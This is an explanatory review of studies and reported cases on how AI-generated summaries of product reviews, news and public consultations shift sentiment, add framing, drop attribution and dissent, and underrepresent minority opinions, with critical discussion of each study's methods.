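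The experiment also had no group that read an accurate summary. A short, tidy paragraph may be more persuasive than a long review even when it keeps the reviewer's tone, and the design can't separate that effect from the effect of changing the tone. The participants weren't spending their own money, and each text came from one reviewer. A real shopper would also see a star rating and other people's opinions.

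### Eighteen attempted fixes

The researchers tested 18 ways of reducing the errors, 15 for summaries and three for a separate experiment on checking news events. The summary methods included instructing the model to preserve the original sentiment, summarizing a text in sections, and adjusting the probability of particular words as the model wrote. The table compares each model's original rate of changed tone with the lowest and highest rates under the 15 methods.

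| Model | Reviews, no fix | Reviews, with fixes | Interviews, no fix | Interviews, with fixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 14.9% | 18.9% to 26.6% | 22.1% | 20.9% to 31.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 14.5% | 13.6% to 21.2% | 21.9% | 21.0% to 31.3% |
| Phi-3 mini | 34.5% | 22.5% to 33.2% | 26.2% | 24.9% to 34.3% |

Every method helped Phi-3 with reviews but made Llama 3.2 worse. The simplest, a prompt telling the model to be unbiased and preserve the original sentiment, gave the best result on interviews for all three models, but the improvement was only about one percentage point, which could be chance with 1,000 texts. The same prompt raised Llama 3.2's rate on reviews from 14.9% to 24.0%. Nearly all the methods, including those designed to prevent it, also made summaries favour the start of the text more often.

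The best result for Llama 3 8B on reviews came from making negative words less likely as the model wrote, which reduced the share of changed labels by 0.9 points. But this would make a model that already softens criticism soften it further. A measure that counts changes regardless of direction can still count this as an improvement.

### Are Amazon's summaries too negative or too positive?

Amazon began showing AI summaries above its customer reviews in August 2023. The company said the summaries used only reviews from verified purchases (Fortune, 2023).

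That December, Bloomberg journalists checked dozens of the summaries and found that some exaggerated complaints, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon’s AI Product Reviews Seen Exaggerating Negative Feedback* (2023). One three-sentence summary ended by saying that opinions on ease of use were mixed. Business Report (2023), which reprinted the story, notes that only four reviews could be read as critical on that point. Those reviews were less than 1% of the product's ratings, but the point took up a third of the summary. Another summary said that some buyers disliked the smell of a brand of tennis balls. Seven reviews mentioned a smell, and the balls averaged 4.7 stars from more than 4,300 ratings (The Star, *Amazon sellers say misleading AI product reviews threaten sales*, 2023).

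The journalists also found summaries that left out criticism, so they had evidence of inconsistency, not of a general negative bias. They compared the number of complaints with the total number of ratings, which probably makes complaints look rarer than they were, since many customers leave stars without writing anything. If only ten people had written about ease of use and four had been critical, "mixed opinions" would describe their reviews fairly. The problem would be that the summary gave so much space to a topic few people had raised.

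Sellers complained that this was costing them sales. Amazon replied that it had heard "very few concerns" and had found an increase in sales in its own analysis, according to Modern Distribution Management's *Amazon’s AI is Writing Misleading Product Reviews*. Both sides have a commercial interest, and overall sales could rise even if the sellers whose products were misdescribed lost sales.

In a later study, *AI Summaries Overrepresent Fake Reviews* (preliminary draft), Zhai and Ching (2026) found a bias toward praise in Amazon's review summaries. According to Amazon's description, as reported in the paper, one program picks out the topics that reviewers mention most often. The system then judges whether each review that mentions a topic is positive or negative about it, combines those judgments into an overall sentiment, and has a small language model write the summary. Reviews that mention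 none of the chosen topics do not affect the summary.

Paid reviewers often know little about the product, so they tend to praise its general merits in similar terms, and on Amazon their fake reviews are longer than genuine ones. They therefore mention more of the common topics. If 20% of a product's reviews were fake and mentioned three topics each, while the genuine reviews mentioned two, the fake reviews would supply 27% of the mentions. Zhai and Ching compared reviews that earlier researchers had identified as fake or authentic, and found that the fake ones did mention more of the common topics.

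They then compared products likely to have fake reviews with products sold by Amazon itself, which rarely have them. They identified the first group by low grades from RateBud, a service that rates how credible a product's reviews are. The products suspected of having fake reviews received more positive summaries, even among products with similar average ratings. After Amazon introduced summaries, the sales ranks of the suspected products improved by an average of 20%, while those of the products Amazon sold worsened by about 10%.

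The evidence on sales is the weakest part, because the two groups of products differ in many ways and anything else that changed around August 2023 could have affected them differently. The result on tone is stronger, but it compares one group of sellers with another, so we can't use it to judge whether Amazon's summaries are generally more positive than the reviews they are based on.

The same design could produce both findings about Amazon. A system that selects topics by how often they appear will favour generic praise. If it then gives each topic a clause or a sentence, a topic that only a few people mention can take up as much space as one that hundreds mention. Amazon may also have changed the system between 2023 and 2026.

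### A positive tilt in hotel summaries

In *Soft Deception by Design*, Quan and Shen (2026) compared TripAdvisor's AI summaries for 905 hotels in 21 US cities with 96,630 source reviews. They scored both with VADER, a program that rates text from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive), mainly by looking up emotional words in a list. The summaries averaged 0.94 and the reviews 0.71. The gap was largest for hotels with around 2.5 to 3 stars and for those with few reviews.

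Part of this gap may come from comparing a single text with an average. Suppose that seven guests in eight write glowing reviews that score 0.94 and the eighth writes an angry one that scores −0.94. The average is about 0.71. A summary that repeats the majority's praise in the majority's tone scores 0.94. This reproduces the study's entire gap without exaggerating anyone's praise, but it leaves out the angry guest. Quan and Shen attribute the gap to models softening criticism, but omitting a minority view can produce the same gap on their measure.

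This explanation works less well for hotels with middling ratings, because they have no majority of glowing reviews for a summary to repeat. The summaries of the weaker hotels scored up to 0.45 points above the reviews, so they probably softened some of the criticism. VADER may exaggerate this effect, since a word list can score a polite criticism such as "guests would appreciate better cleaning" as positive. The summaries' scores also varied less from hotel to hotel than the reviews' scores did, which makes good and bad hotels harder to tell apart.

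### What summaries do to shoppers

In a field experiment on the travel site Trip.com, Wang, Tong and Dong (2025, *When Generative Artificial Intelligence Meets Human Reviews*) found that adding AI summaries raised purchase rates. Users also spent less of their effort reading detailed reviews and looked at more hotels instead. Real purchases are better evidence about buying than hypothetical choices, but they don't show that the summaries misled anyone. People may have bought more because the summaries saved them time or helped them find a hotel that suited them. The change in browsing matters more for accuracy, because customers who skip the reviews can't notice what the summary left out.

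Readers who go on to read the reviews can correct a first impression. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) showed 278 Americans the Amazon descriptions of a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and garbage bags. Participants then saw an AI summary and customer reviews, in either order. After each step, they rated the product and how likely they were to buy it for a friend. The researchers made positive and negative versions of each summary by reversing its judgments, so praise for the camera's picture quality became concern about it.

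Whichever source participants saw first anchored their opinions. Reviews could shift an opinion formed from a summary, but a summary could not shift one formed from reviews. When the two conflicted, participants sided more with the reviews, although the researchers had predicted the opposite. Participants also rated the reviews as more helpful, even when the summary had influenced them more.

Amazon puts the summary above the reviews, where it has the most influence. The experiment made participants look at both, so it shows what happens when people keep reading. If Amazon's customers behave like Trip.com's, many will stop reading after the summary.

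Negative summaries changed opinions more than positive ones did. An exaggerated complaint may therefore cost an honest seller more than exaggerated praise earns a dishonest one. But part of this difference could come from the order of the experiment. Everyone read the seller's own description first, which probably left more room for opinions to fall than to rise.

### Delighted buyers and angry buyers

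Suppose twenty people each give one kettle three stars. Another kettle gets five stars from ten people and one star from ten others because it leaked. Both kettles average three stars, and "customers have mixed opinions" could describe either. But the first kettle is consistently mediocre, while the second may be excellent or may leak. The variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean, is 0 for the first kettle and 4 for the second.

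A system that combines judgments on each topic into a single label loses this difference. If half the reviewers love a feature and half hate it, the positive and negative judgments cancel out, and the label "neutral" makes the product sound unremarkable. This problem is separate from ambivalence, because each reviewer may be certain. A summary could avoid it by stating how many people held each view and why. The reasons matter because buyers can consult their own preferences when reviewers disagree over taste, but a split over leaks means that some of the kettles are defective.

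In *SUMFORU*, Feng and Jiang (2025) trained a small model, Qwen3 4B, to write summaries for a particular kind of buyer. The model receives a description of the buyer and up to 50 reviews, then writes two or three sentences and scores the product's suitability from 1 to 10. They compared the original model with one given a better prompt, one trained on a larger model's summaries, and one trained further with reinforcement learning, using another model's preferences as the reward.

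The paper's clearest example is a blonde wig with 20 reviews, of which nine gave it five stars and eleven gave it three or fewer. The intended buyer wanted a realistic wig with no visible construction. The original model's summary included praise for the wig's "ample parting space", although one reviewer had written that there was none. It omitted every complaint, and the model scored the wig 9 out of 10. The version with the better prompt scored it 8, and the one trained on summaries scored it 6. The version with reinforcement learning produced a summary that included both the widespread praise and the repeated complaints about visible tracks, shedding and poor fit, and scored the wig 4.

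Feng and Jiang compared two product categories to see whether this held more widely. Ratings of the same product varied more for handmade goods (average variance 1.70) than for CDs (1.17). An LLM judge also scored the fully trained model higher on handmade goods, for example 0.667 against 0.563 on whether the summary matched its suitability score. The researchers conclude that their training is most useful where reviews conflict. Two categories are too few to establish this, since handmade goods and CDs differ in many other ways. The judge also did not check whether each summary included both groups of buyers. When three people ranked summaries for ten products, the fully trained model won 80% of the time.

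The reviews were also more divided than the ones a shopper would see, because the researchers had removed positive reviews that no one had marked as helpful. Their prompt instructs the model to ignore negative points that only one reviewer raises. This stops one bad delivery from dominating a summary, but it would also hide the only report of a kettle catching fire. For sensitive uses such as travel and accommodation, Feng and Jiang suggest adding a rule-based filter that always shows safety warnings, even if the model omits them.

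## Summaries of news: framing, negativity and lost attribution

*AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026) describes a nine-country survey in which an average of 20% of respondents had seen a bullet-point AI news summary in the past week. Much of the news consists of claims by people who often disagree, so a summary has to keep track of who said what as well as what happened. Even a summary with no factual errors can favour one side's account.

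### Measuring framing

Pastorino and Moosavi (2025), in *Frame In, Frame Out*, measured how often news summaries steer readers toward an interpretation. They collected 15,499 summaries written by 27 systems. The systems had summarized BBC News articles from XSum, a dataset that pairs each article with a one-sentence summary written by a person. A summary counted as "framed" if it presented the story from an identifiable angle, for example by using evaluative wording or assigning blame.

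In one case, the human-written summary said that, according to a study, people in South Africa had sold donkey, water buffalo and goat meat as burgers and sausages. A system's summary of the same article described the country as "hit by a growing scandal". Both may be accurate, but the system's version adds a judgment of how serious the news is and leaves out the study behind the claim.

Three language models (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1-nano) labelled every summary, and the majority label was used. To check these labels, an expert in linguistics labelled 320 randomly chosen system summaries, consulting a second expert in doubtful cases. The majority labels agreed with the experts' labels with a kappa of 0.62, which is fairly good for such a subjective judgment.

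Pastorino and Moosavi then used the expert labels to correct for the jury's errors. The experts agreed with 77.8% of the jury's "framed" labels, and they found framing in 16.3% of the summaries that the jury had labelled "not framed". Each flagged summary therefore counts as 0.778 of a framed summary, and each unflagged one as 0.163. If the jury flags 60 of 100 summaries, the corrected rate is:

(60 × 0.778 + 40 × 0.163) / 100 = 53.2%

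If it flags only 24, the corrected rate is 31.1%. These rates happen to match the published rates for human writers, which were about 53% for political news, the highest of six topics, and 31% for health and science, the lowest.

The correction pulls every rate toward the middle. Even if the jury flagged nothing, the corrected rate would be 16.3%. The correction is reasonable for the collection as a whole but less so for a topic where framing is rare, because a larger share of the jury's flags there will be false alarms. An alternative is to assume that the jury misses the same share of framed summaries, and wrongly flags the same share of unframed ones, in every topic. If it flagged 40% to 50% of the expert sample, which fits the published kappa, the human rate for health and science would be 5% to 15% and the rate for politics 63% to 74%. The gaps between topics, and between systems and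 people, may therefore be wider than the published ones. But the experts labelled only system-written summaries, so the study can't show whether the jury judges human writing equally well.

### Which systems framed more than people did

The larger systems, including versions of GPT-4, Claude and Llama, often had higher framing rates than the human writers. Nearly all exceeded the human rate for politics, and many did for health and science. Smaller systems such as BART and FLAN-T5 often scored below the human rate, but Pastorino and Moosavi warn that their summaries may have been too poorly written to convey an interpretation. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, since larger models in the same family tended to frame slightly less often.

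Systems with additional training on XSum had lower rates than their base versions, by 8 to 19 percentage points (95% confidence interval). This is partly expected, because the training taught them to imitate the kind of summary used as the human baseline.

Length may also have contributed to framing. Framed texts averaged 147 words and unframed ones 83, according to the paper, whereas the human summary of the South African story had 19. If those figures are right, many systems wrote far more than one sentence, which left more room for an evaluative phrase. Training on XSum teaches a system to be brief, which could have reduced framing. But the correlation between length and framing was only 0.19, so length is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

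The yes-or-no label doesn't show whether a frame came from the source, so higher rates for systems could mean that systems add frames or that journalists remove them. For example, a BBC report on a budget may consist largely of ministers praising it and opponents attacking it. A summary that repeats an opponent's word "reckless" and one that invents the word would both be labelled "framed", while a journalist's summary that left the word out would not.

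The label also doesn't record which side a summary favours, so it can't distinguish a system that always favoured the government from one that favoured each side equally often. And a summary can frame a story by leaving things out, which the jury could detect only by reading the article. The paper describes the jury as labelling summaries and doesn't mention showing it the articles.

The study is therefore reasonable evidence that the larger systems wrote more interpretive summaries than the BBC's journalists did, but not evidence of a consistent slant. It is also dated, because Pastorino and Moosavi took all 27 systems from two collections published in 2024.

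### Do models favour bad news?

A preference for negative content would slant summaries consistently. Alessa and colleagues counted changes of tone in summaries of broadcast interviews, but their rates don't show which way the tone changed, so they can't establish whether summaries have this preference. More relevant evidence comes from experiments modelled on the game of telephone, in which each participant retells a story received from the previous one.

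Acerbi and Stubbersfield ran such experiments with language models in 2023. According to *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (Perez, Kovač and colleagues, 2024), the models, like people, often favoured negative over positive information, both in the details they kept and in those they added. Models of that generation are long out of date, and later experiments have not found a general drift toward the negative.

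Perez and colleagues passed 20 human-written texts through chains of 50 retellings, using six models that included GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3 70B. A program scored the tone of each version from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive). The spread of scores changed little when the models were told to rephrase a text without changing its meaning. But the tone tended to become more positive when they were given a freer task, either continuing the text or taking inspiration from it.

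To estimate where the tone would eventually settle, the researchers fitted a line that predicts a text's final score from its initial score:

final = I + s × initial

If s is between −1 and 1, repeating the process brings every text closer to a point of attraction, I/(1 − s). For example, with I = 0.1 and s = 0.8, a text that starts at −0.5 reaches −0.3 after one chain and −0.14 after two, and eventually approaches 0.5. The pull was weakest for rephrasing. The point of attraction also depended on the model, and was lower for Llama 3 8B than for most of the others.

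Summarizing gives a model more freedom than rephrasing, because it has to choose what to keep. In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) came closer to testing summarization by telling Gemini 3.0 Flash to pass on "the important parts" of a text through chains of 100 retellings. Emotional intensity fell, especially for morally charged negative emotions.

That is the opposite of what we would expect if models favored bad news, but the two kinds of experiment measured different things. A model could report every death in a disaster and leave out the survivors' anger, so a muted tone doesn't rule out a preference for negative facts. Neither of the newer studies tested which facts models keep when a news story contains both good and bad ones. For now, the evidence doesn't support a general claim that AI news summaries are too negative.

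### How attribution disappears

The loss of attribution is clearer in Ghafouri and Ferrara's chains. The researchers wrote a 195-word news article about a city called Riverside, whose council had voted 6–3 to spend $4.7 million on renovating libraries. In the article, the library director called the plan "a turning point", while a councilman who had voted against it warned of "cost overruns". The researchers marked 26 items in the article, such as names, figures, quotes and hedges, and ran 100 separate chains.

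After 100 retellings, an average of 8.8 items remained in about 50 words. That was a third of the items in a quarter of the words, so the total loss was no more than one would expect from shortening. But the losses were uneven. The city's name survived in every chain and the council's in half of them, while fewer than a quarter of the quotes, claims, hedges and percentages survived. Hedges and claims had a half-life of one retelling, so about half were gone after the first. An ordinary summary would therefore probably lose many of them too.

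Almost all of the article's dissent was in these easily lost details: the councilman's objection, the quote, the prediction that costs were "likely to increase", and a survey in which 27% of residents opposed the plan. The director's praise was just as easy to lose, so the losses weren't specific to the critic. But a version that keeps only the city, the money and the libraries reads like an announcement, and readers would not learn that anyone had objected.

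The test used one invented article and one model, and some categories contained only one or two items. The 100% survival rate for places, for example, is based on one word, "Riverside". The instruction to share the important parts also gave the model a reason to drop quotes. The chains did not always make text more certain, and in a separate test very assertive passages became more tentative.

In another experiment, the source described three perspectives on how organizations should handle personal data, using phrases such as "one perspective emphasizes". After 100 retellings, the texts kept recognizable keywords for an average of 0.91 of the three perspectives. An LLM judge rated each text on a scale from 1 (reporting people's viewpoints) to 5 (presenting an analytical framework), and the average rose from 1.33 to 3.29. Language about pillars and principles tended to replace phrases such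 as "some people argue". The texts rarely recommended a position, but they no longer made clear that the positions belonged to people who disagreed.

Ghafouri and Ferrara also showed original and relayed texts to human readers. They rated the relayed versions as more credible and polished but less balanced, and remembered fewer facts from them.

### Opinion, context and sources in AI assistants

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC tested attribution in AI assistants' answers about real news for *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). In the study, 271 journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries rated answers to questions such as "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" without knowing which assistant had produced each one. The broadcasters collected the answers in May and June 2025 from the free versions of ChatGPT (running GPT-4o),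 Gemini (2.5 Flash), Copilot and Perplexity.

The main results cover 2,709 answers to 30 shared questions. The assistants searched the web and combined what they found, so a fault could come from poor searching or poor summarizing.

The study's best-known figure is that 45% of the answers had at least one significant problem, a total that combines several kinds of fault. 20% of answers had significant inaccuracies, which a reader could check. For example, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each named Francis as the current pope after his death. The table shows faults that can mislead even when every statement is true. Its percentages are calculated from the published counts.

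| Significant problem | ChatGPT | Copilot | Gemini | Perplexity | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion presented as fact | 8 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Missing context | 10 | 23 | 13 | 10 | 14 |
| Missing or unsupportive sources | 24 | 15 | 72 | 15 | 31 |
| Opinion added to a broadcaster's content | 4 | 3 | 11 | 7 | 6 |

The last row covers only the 2,221 answers that used or referred to the broadcaster's own reporting.

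One Copilot answer stated that NATO membership "provides the best security guarantees in modern history", though its source was an interview with a Czech politician. Another answer presented as fact the White House's account of how it had calculated tariffs, which several economists had disputed. Leaving out "according to the White House" has much the same effect as dropping a hedge. Significant faults of this kind affected 6% of answers, or 24% when minor ones are included.

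Missing context can reverse the impression that a true statement gives. ChatGPT reported that climate change had intensified 25 of 219 extreme weather events in 2024, or 11%. According to the source, researchers had enough information to investigate only 29 of the events, so climate change had intensified 86% of those they investigated. In another case, Copilot used an article about a radio debate but presented only one of the two opposing views. Copilot had the most trouble with context, and the Swedish broadcaster SVT suggested that this was because it gave the shortest answers.

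The sourcing figure mostly concerns links that were missing or did not support the claim. Gemini accounts for 57% of the significant cases, and without it the rate falls from 31% to 18%.

Some answers attributed views to the wrong source. Gemini listed SVT among the critics of Hungary's prime minister, Viktor Orbán, when SVT had only reported criticism by others. The test may have encouraged such mistakes, because each question asked the assistant to use the broadcaster's sources where possible. The report suggests that Gemini sometimes complied by naming the broadcaster without using its work.

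The ratings also have no human baseline, because the journalists did not rate news briefs by other journalists. They also had a stake in how the assistants treated their employers' work. The share of answers that presented opinion as fact ranged from 1% to 17% across the participating organizations, which may reflect different standards as well as different languages. Each broadcaster's project team rechecked the significant problems its journalists had flagged, which would remove false alarms but not find problems the journalists had missed.

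There are signs of improvement. The BBC had run a similar test in December 2024, and its own results can be compared across the two rounds:

| Significant problem | December 2024 (362 answers) | May–June 2025 (237 answers) |
|---|---|---|
| Any | 51% | 37% |
| Inaccuracy | 31% | 25% |
| Missing context | 22% | 13% |
| Opinion presented as fact | 12% | 3% |

Answers that presented opinion as fact fell the most proportionally, from about 43 to 7. The assistants improved even though the first round used paid versions of three of them and the second used free ones. But the second round was less likely to include fast-moving stories, which assistants handle badly, so some of the improvement may come from easier questions.

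These are still the broadcasters' latest figures. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) shows the 2025 results still in use in July 2026. By then, 10% of people in a large international survey were using chatbots for news. Huo (2026), in *AI chatbots may be better than search engines*, describes a newer test by NPR and NewsGuard in which chatbots mostly debunked foreign propaganda, while AI summaries above search results did worse. The test measured accuracy, not attribution.

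### Apple's notification summaries

Apple's summaries of iPhone notifications shortened news alerts that were already only a headline long. Willison (2024) describes one that reduced a *New York Times* headline about an International Criminal Court arrest warrant for Benjamin Netanyahu to "Netanyahu arrested". Leaving out the warrant changed a court order into an arrest that had not happened, and the summary had no other text from which a reader could recover the original meaning.

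Other mistaken summaries kept the BBC's name but attached it to false claims it had never made. Some users received an alert with the BBC's logo saying that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of killing the chief executive of UnitedHealthcare, had shot himself. Another alert named Luke Littler as the winner of the world darts final before the match took place, according to Advanced Television's *Apple suspends AI news after BBC complaints* (2025).

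These examples came to light because people complained, so they don't show how often the summaries were wrong. Willison understood that the feature ran on a small model on the phone, with about 3 billion parameters, and a larger model might have made fewer mistakes. Apple suspended the summaries for news apps in January 2025. It kept them for other apps but put them in italics and added a warning that they might contain errors, as The Decoder reported in *Apple pauses AI-generated news summaries after serious accuracy issues surface*. Such a warning gives readers a reason to open the article, but it would not have told them that "Netanyahu arrested" came from a story about an arrest warrant.

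## Summaries of public consultations: which opinions are left out

A summary of a public consultation, in which a government invites comments on its plans, is harder to check than a news alert. Readers can compare a misleading alert with other reports of the same event, but the government may never publish the consultation responses. A large consultation can attract tens of thousands of responses, so the officials who act on the results are likely to rely on a summary too.

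A summary of public comments that covers only the most common opinions can leave out something important. US law requires federal agencies to take comments on proposed regulations from anyone and to answer the significant ones, and a point can be significant even if only one person makes it. *DOCKET* (2026), a study of such comments, found that no single group raised the full set of concerns. Industry wrote mainly about costs, law firms about the agency's legal authority, and labour unions about safety.

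### Proportional and equal coverage

Suppose 100 people respond to a council's plan to close a shopping street to cars on Saturdays. Ninety support it because the street would be safer and quieter. Eight oppose it because they expect the shops to lose trade. Two point out that ambulances have no other route to a care home.

The council needs to know which views people hold, including the rare ones, and how common each is. If a 100-word summary gives each view space in proportion to the number of people who hold it, the supporters get 90 words, the opponents get eight and the other two people get two, which is too few to explain the problem with the ambulances. If each view gets about 33 words, the council learns about the care home but may think that opinion is evenly split.

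Counts resolve much of this conflict, because a number shows how common a view is without taking up space in proportion to it:

> Of 100 respondents, 90 supported the closure for safety and quiet. Eight opposed it because they expected shops to lose trade. Two warned that it would block the only ambulance route to a care home.

The last two people get 14 of the summary's 35 words, but no reader would mistake them for 40% of the respondents. Giving rare views their own mention works less well when 50,000 people respond and give hundreds of rare reasons. Someone then has to decide which reasons to include, and can't decide by frequency. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (Enríquez, Pei and Pentland, 2026) argues that AI summaries should both preserve minority perspectives and reflect the distribution of preferences, and acknowledges that this is difficult.

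Average scores can hide the neglect of minority opinions. Suppose that 90 people support a proposal and ten do not, and that one summary has a representativeness of 0.9 for the supporters and 0.1 for the others. Its average is 0.82. A summary that scores 0.8 for everybody averages 0.80, so a researcher who compared only the averages would prefer the one that barely represents the ten. To find out whether summaries neglect minorities, researchers have to score the minority and everyone else separately.

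### How DeliberationBank works

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (Zhu and colleagues, 2025) makes that comparison for 18 language models, using a dataset called DeliberationBank. The researchers asked Americans ten questions, such as whether the government should accept more refugees and how people would change the tipping system. Each question went to a different group of 300 people, for a total of 3,000 written opinions.

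Five models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrote 750 summaries of sets of these opinions. Another 4,500 people then judged the summaries, six to each. Each person first wrote their own opinion on the question, then rated from 1 to 5 how well the summary represented it, how informative and how neutral the summary was, and how much they would approve of policymakers using it. They also compared the summary with a second one.

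Zhu and colleagues used 80% of these judgments to train a small model, DeliberationJudge, to predict how a person with a given opinion would score a summary. All 18 models then summarized sets of 10 to 300 opinions, and DeliberationJudge scored each summary against every opinion in its set. The models' average scores across the four measures ranged only from 0.55 for the tiny Qwen3 0.6B to 0.62 for GPT-5-mini. Scores improved with the number of opinions up to about 100, then levelled off.

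The models date from 2025 or earlier. The researchers prompted them for "an overall summary of the comments", with percentages if they needed statistics, and didn't mention minority views. The results therefore show what these models did by default, not how much a better instruction would have helped. The researchers also collected no human-written summaries for comparison.

### Two definitions of a minority

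To study minority opinions, the researchers collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions: whether the Trump administration's tariffs would be good or bad for the United States, and how AI had changed the respondent's life. They identified minority opinions in two ways.

In the self-reported version, people counted as a minority if they answered "yes" when asked whether their opinion differed from that of most Americans, but not if they answered "no" or "I'm not sure".

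In the automatic version, a program turned each opinion into an embedding and looked for opinions with few close neighbours. It first grouped the opinions, by stance for tariffs and by topic for AI. Within each group, it calculated a local outlier factor from the 20 nearest neighbours of each opinion:

local outlier factor = average density around the neighbours / density around the opinion

The program scored each opinion by comparing how closely other opinions cluster around it with how closely they cluster around its neighbours. An opinion in a crowded area scores about 1, and one whose neighbours are in areas three times as dense scores 3. The program labelled the highest-scoring 10% in each group as minority opinions.

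The program compares people only with others on the same side of the tariff question, so it can't identify a side as a minority, however few people are on it. In the street example, it would look for people with unusual reasons and could miss the eight opponents. It also labels 10% of opinions as minority views even if none of them is unusual.

The two methods picked out largely different people. Of the opinions selected by at least one method, only 9% on tariffs and 10% on AI were selected by both. Judging by the published figures, this overlap seems close to chance. If the paper's "intersection rate" is a share of all 1,000 opinions, both methods selected 18 of the tariff opinions, and random selections of the same sizes would share about 12. People are evidently poor judges of whether their reasoning is unusual, but they hadn't seen anyone else's answers.

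### How much worse summaries represent minorities

The table shows how much lower representativeness was for each group than for the remaining opinions. The figures for all ten topics come from the original sets of 300 opinions.

| Group | Tariffs | AI's effect on life | All ten topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reported minority | up to 0.08 | about 0.02 | not tested |
| Automatically detected minority | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.036 |
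| Randomly chosen opinions | 0.001 to 0.002 | 0.001 to 0.002 | 0.001 |

Across the ten topics, all 18 models represented automatically detected minorities less well than random groups of the same size, with gaps between 0.031 and 0.040. Group size therefore can't explain the gaps, which were so similar that switching from one of these models to another would have made little difference.

These gaps are larger than they look on a scale from 0 to 1, because Zhu and colleagues converted the human ratings so that one point on the raters' five-point scale became 0.125. A gap of 0.08 is therefore about two thirds of a point, 0.036 is a little under a third, and 0.02 is about a sixth.

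An average gap can also combine many harmless cases with a few serious ones. Suppose that summaries either omit an opinion entirely (the lowest human rating, converted to 0.25) or capture it fully (the highest, converted to 0.75). A gap of 0.036 would then mean that summaries omitted about seven more of every 100 minority opinions than of every 100 others, and a gap of 0.08 would mean 16 more. Slightly weaker coverage of every minority opinion could produce the same gaps. The averages don't show which happened, although the difference would matter to people whose opinions were omitted.

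Some of the missing opinions may not matter to policymakers. The program selected one respondent who uses AI to help ferment kombucha and another who thought tariffs were good because they restarted conversations about race. The measure treats both omissions alike, although a policymaker might want to know about the tariff argument even if only one person makes it.

### When the missing dissent is doubt

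Many people who considered themselves in the minority wrote in uncertain language. One answered the tariff question with "I'm not sure" and said more data was needed. Zhu and colleagues suggest that summaries leave out such opinions because their writers express them with less confidence or clarity.

If so, a summary can lose both doubt and dissent in a single omission. A model that drops "may" from a scientific finding still reports the finding, but a summary that gives only the shares of people who expect tariffs to help or to hurt leaves out the entire opinion of respondents who think nobody knows yet.

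Some of the self-reported gap may also not be about minorities. The researchers note that the "I'm not sure" answer resembled many mainstream responses. People who can't decide may feel out of step with a country that seems to have taken sides, even if many others can't decide either. In that case, the summaries would be neglecting a fairly common doubt that undecided people believed to be rare.

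The evidence for the link is weak. The paper gives examples of uncertain answers but doesn't count them, and it doesn't test whether uncertain opinions score lower than confident ones on the same side. A researcher could test this with the existing data by comparing hedged and unhedged opinions among people who did not consider themselves a minority. If the hedged opinions scored lower, that would show that summaries underrepresent doubt even when it doesn't come from people who see themselves as a minority.

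### Can the judge recognize a minority view?

All of these gaps are based on scores from DeliberationJudge, a trained judge model. Its scores had a correlation of about 0.48 with people's ratings, or 0.47 for representativeness alone. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best general-purpose LLM judge in the same comparison, had a correlation of about 0.20. DeliberationJudge's correlation for representativeness also fell to 0.20 on two topics outside its training, school phone bans and flexible working. The minority tests used topics from its training, where it was more reliable.

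The judge's ranking of five models by representativeness had a correlation of 0.60 with the human ranking. With only five models, a random ranking would do at least that well more than one time in six.

Random errors matter less than these correlations suggest, because they mostly cancel out over hundreds of opinions. A consistent bias against unusual opinions would not cancel out, and the training data could have caused one. The raters' own opinions had not gone into the summaries. A rater with a rare view would often have given even a faithful summary a low score, because nobody in the source shared that view. The judge could have learned from such ratings to give unusual opinions low scores whatever the summary contains.

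The random control can't rule this out, because randomly chosen opinions are mostly ordinary. A better check would be to state a rare opinion explicitly in a summary and see whether the judge's score rises as much as it does when a common opinion is added. Until someone does this, the study is good evidence that its judge gives minority opinions lower scores, but only moderate evidence that the summaries leave them out.

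The paper is also inconsistent about whether the order of the opinions matters. Its introduction lists order bias among the systematic biases found, but its results section reports no meaningful effect of order. In an appendix, tests of GPT-5-mini and Qwen3 30B on 500 and 1,000 comments showed no consistent rise or fall in representativeness from the start of the list to the end. This supports the results section, but only for two models. Alessa and colleagues did find that summaries favour the start of a text, but they studied single reviews and interviews, which can open with a verdict in a way that a list of separate comments cannot.

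### The Habermas Machine: letting people object to the summary

The participants in DeliberationBank had no chance to respond to a summary that misrepresented them, unlike those in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024). The researchers in the 2024 study, most of them at Google DeepMind, built the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, and tested it with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom.

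Participants in groups of about five each wrote a private opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model wrote many candidate statements. A second model predicted how each member would rank them, and the system used a voting rule to choose the best ones. The members then ranked these themselves and wrote private critiques of the winner. The system used the critiques to write revised statements, and the group voted again.

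In three sets of experiments, participants preferred the revised statement to the original 64% to 68% of the time. They might have preferred any second version after working on a critique, so the researchers ran another experiment with 50 groups. After everyone had written critiques, participants ranked statements from a system that had been given the critiques or from one that had not. They ranked the statements from the system with the critiques higher, which is good evidence that the content of the critiques mattered.

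To see whose views shaped the statements, Tessler and colleagues turned the opinions and the winning statement into embeddings and calculated which mixture of opinions best predicted the statement. The opinions of the minority, defined as the side with fewer members in the group, had a noticeable weight in the mixture, and the researchers concluded that the revised statements incorporated minority critiques. Support for the majority's position nevertheless grew during the discussion.

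A weight in an embedding is weak evidence that a statement reports dissent. Truong and colleagues found that an embedding model can give a claim and its opposite a high similarity score, so a statement that mentions a critic's topic may score well even if it contradicts the critic's point.

Unlike DeliberationBank, the study compares the machine with people. In 75 groups, a member with training and a financial incentive also wrote a statement, and the other members preferred the machine's version 56% of the time. A separate set of 155 outside raters gave the machine's statements higher scores for capturing the majority's view. They found no significant difference in whether the statements included the minority's view, although the machine's were about 20 words longer on average and so had more room for it.

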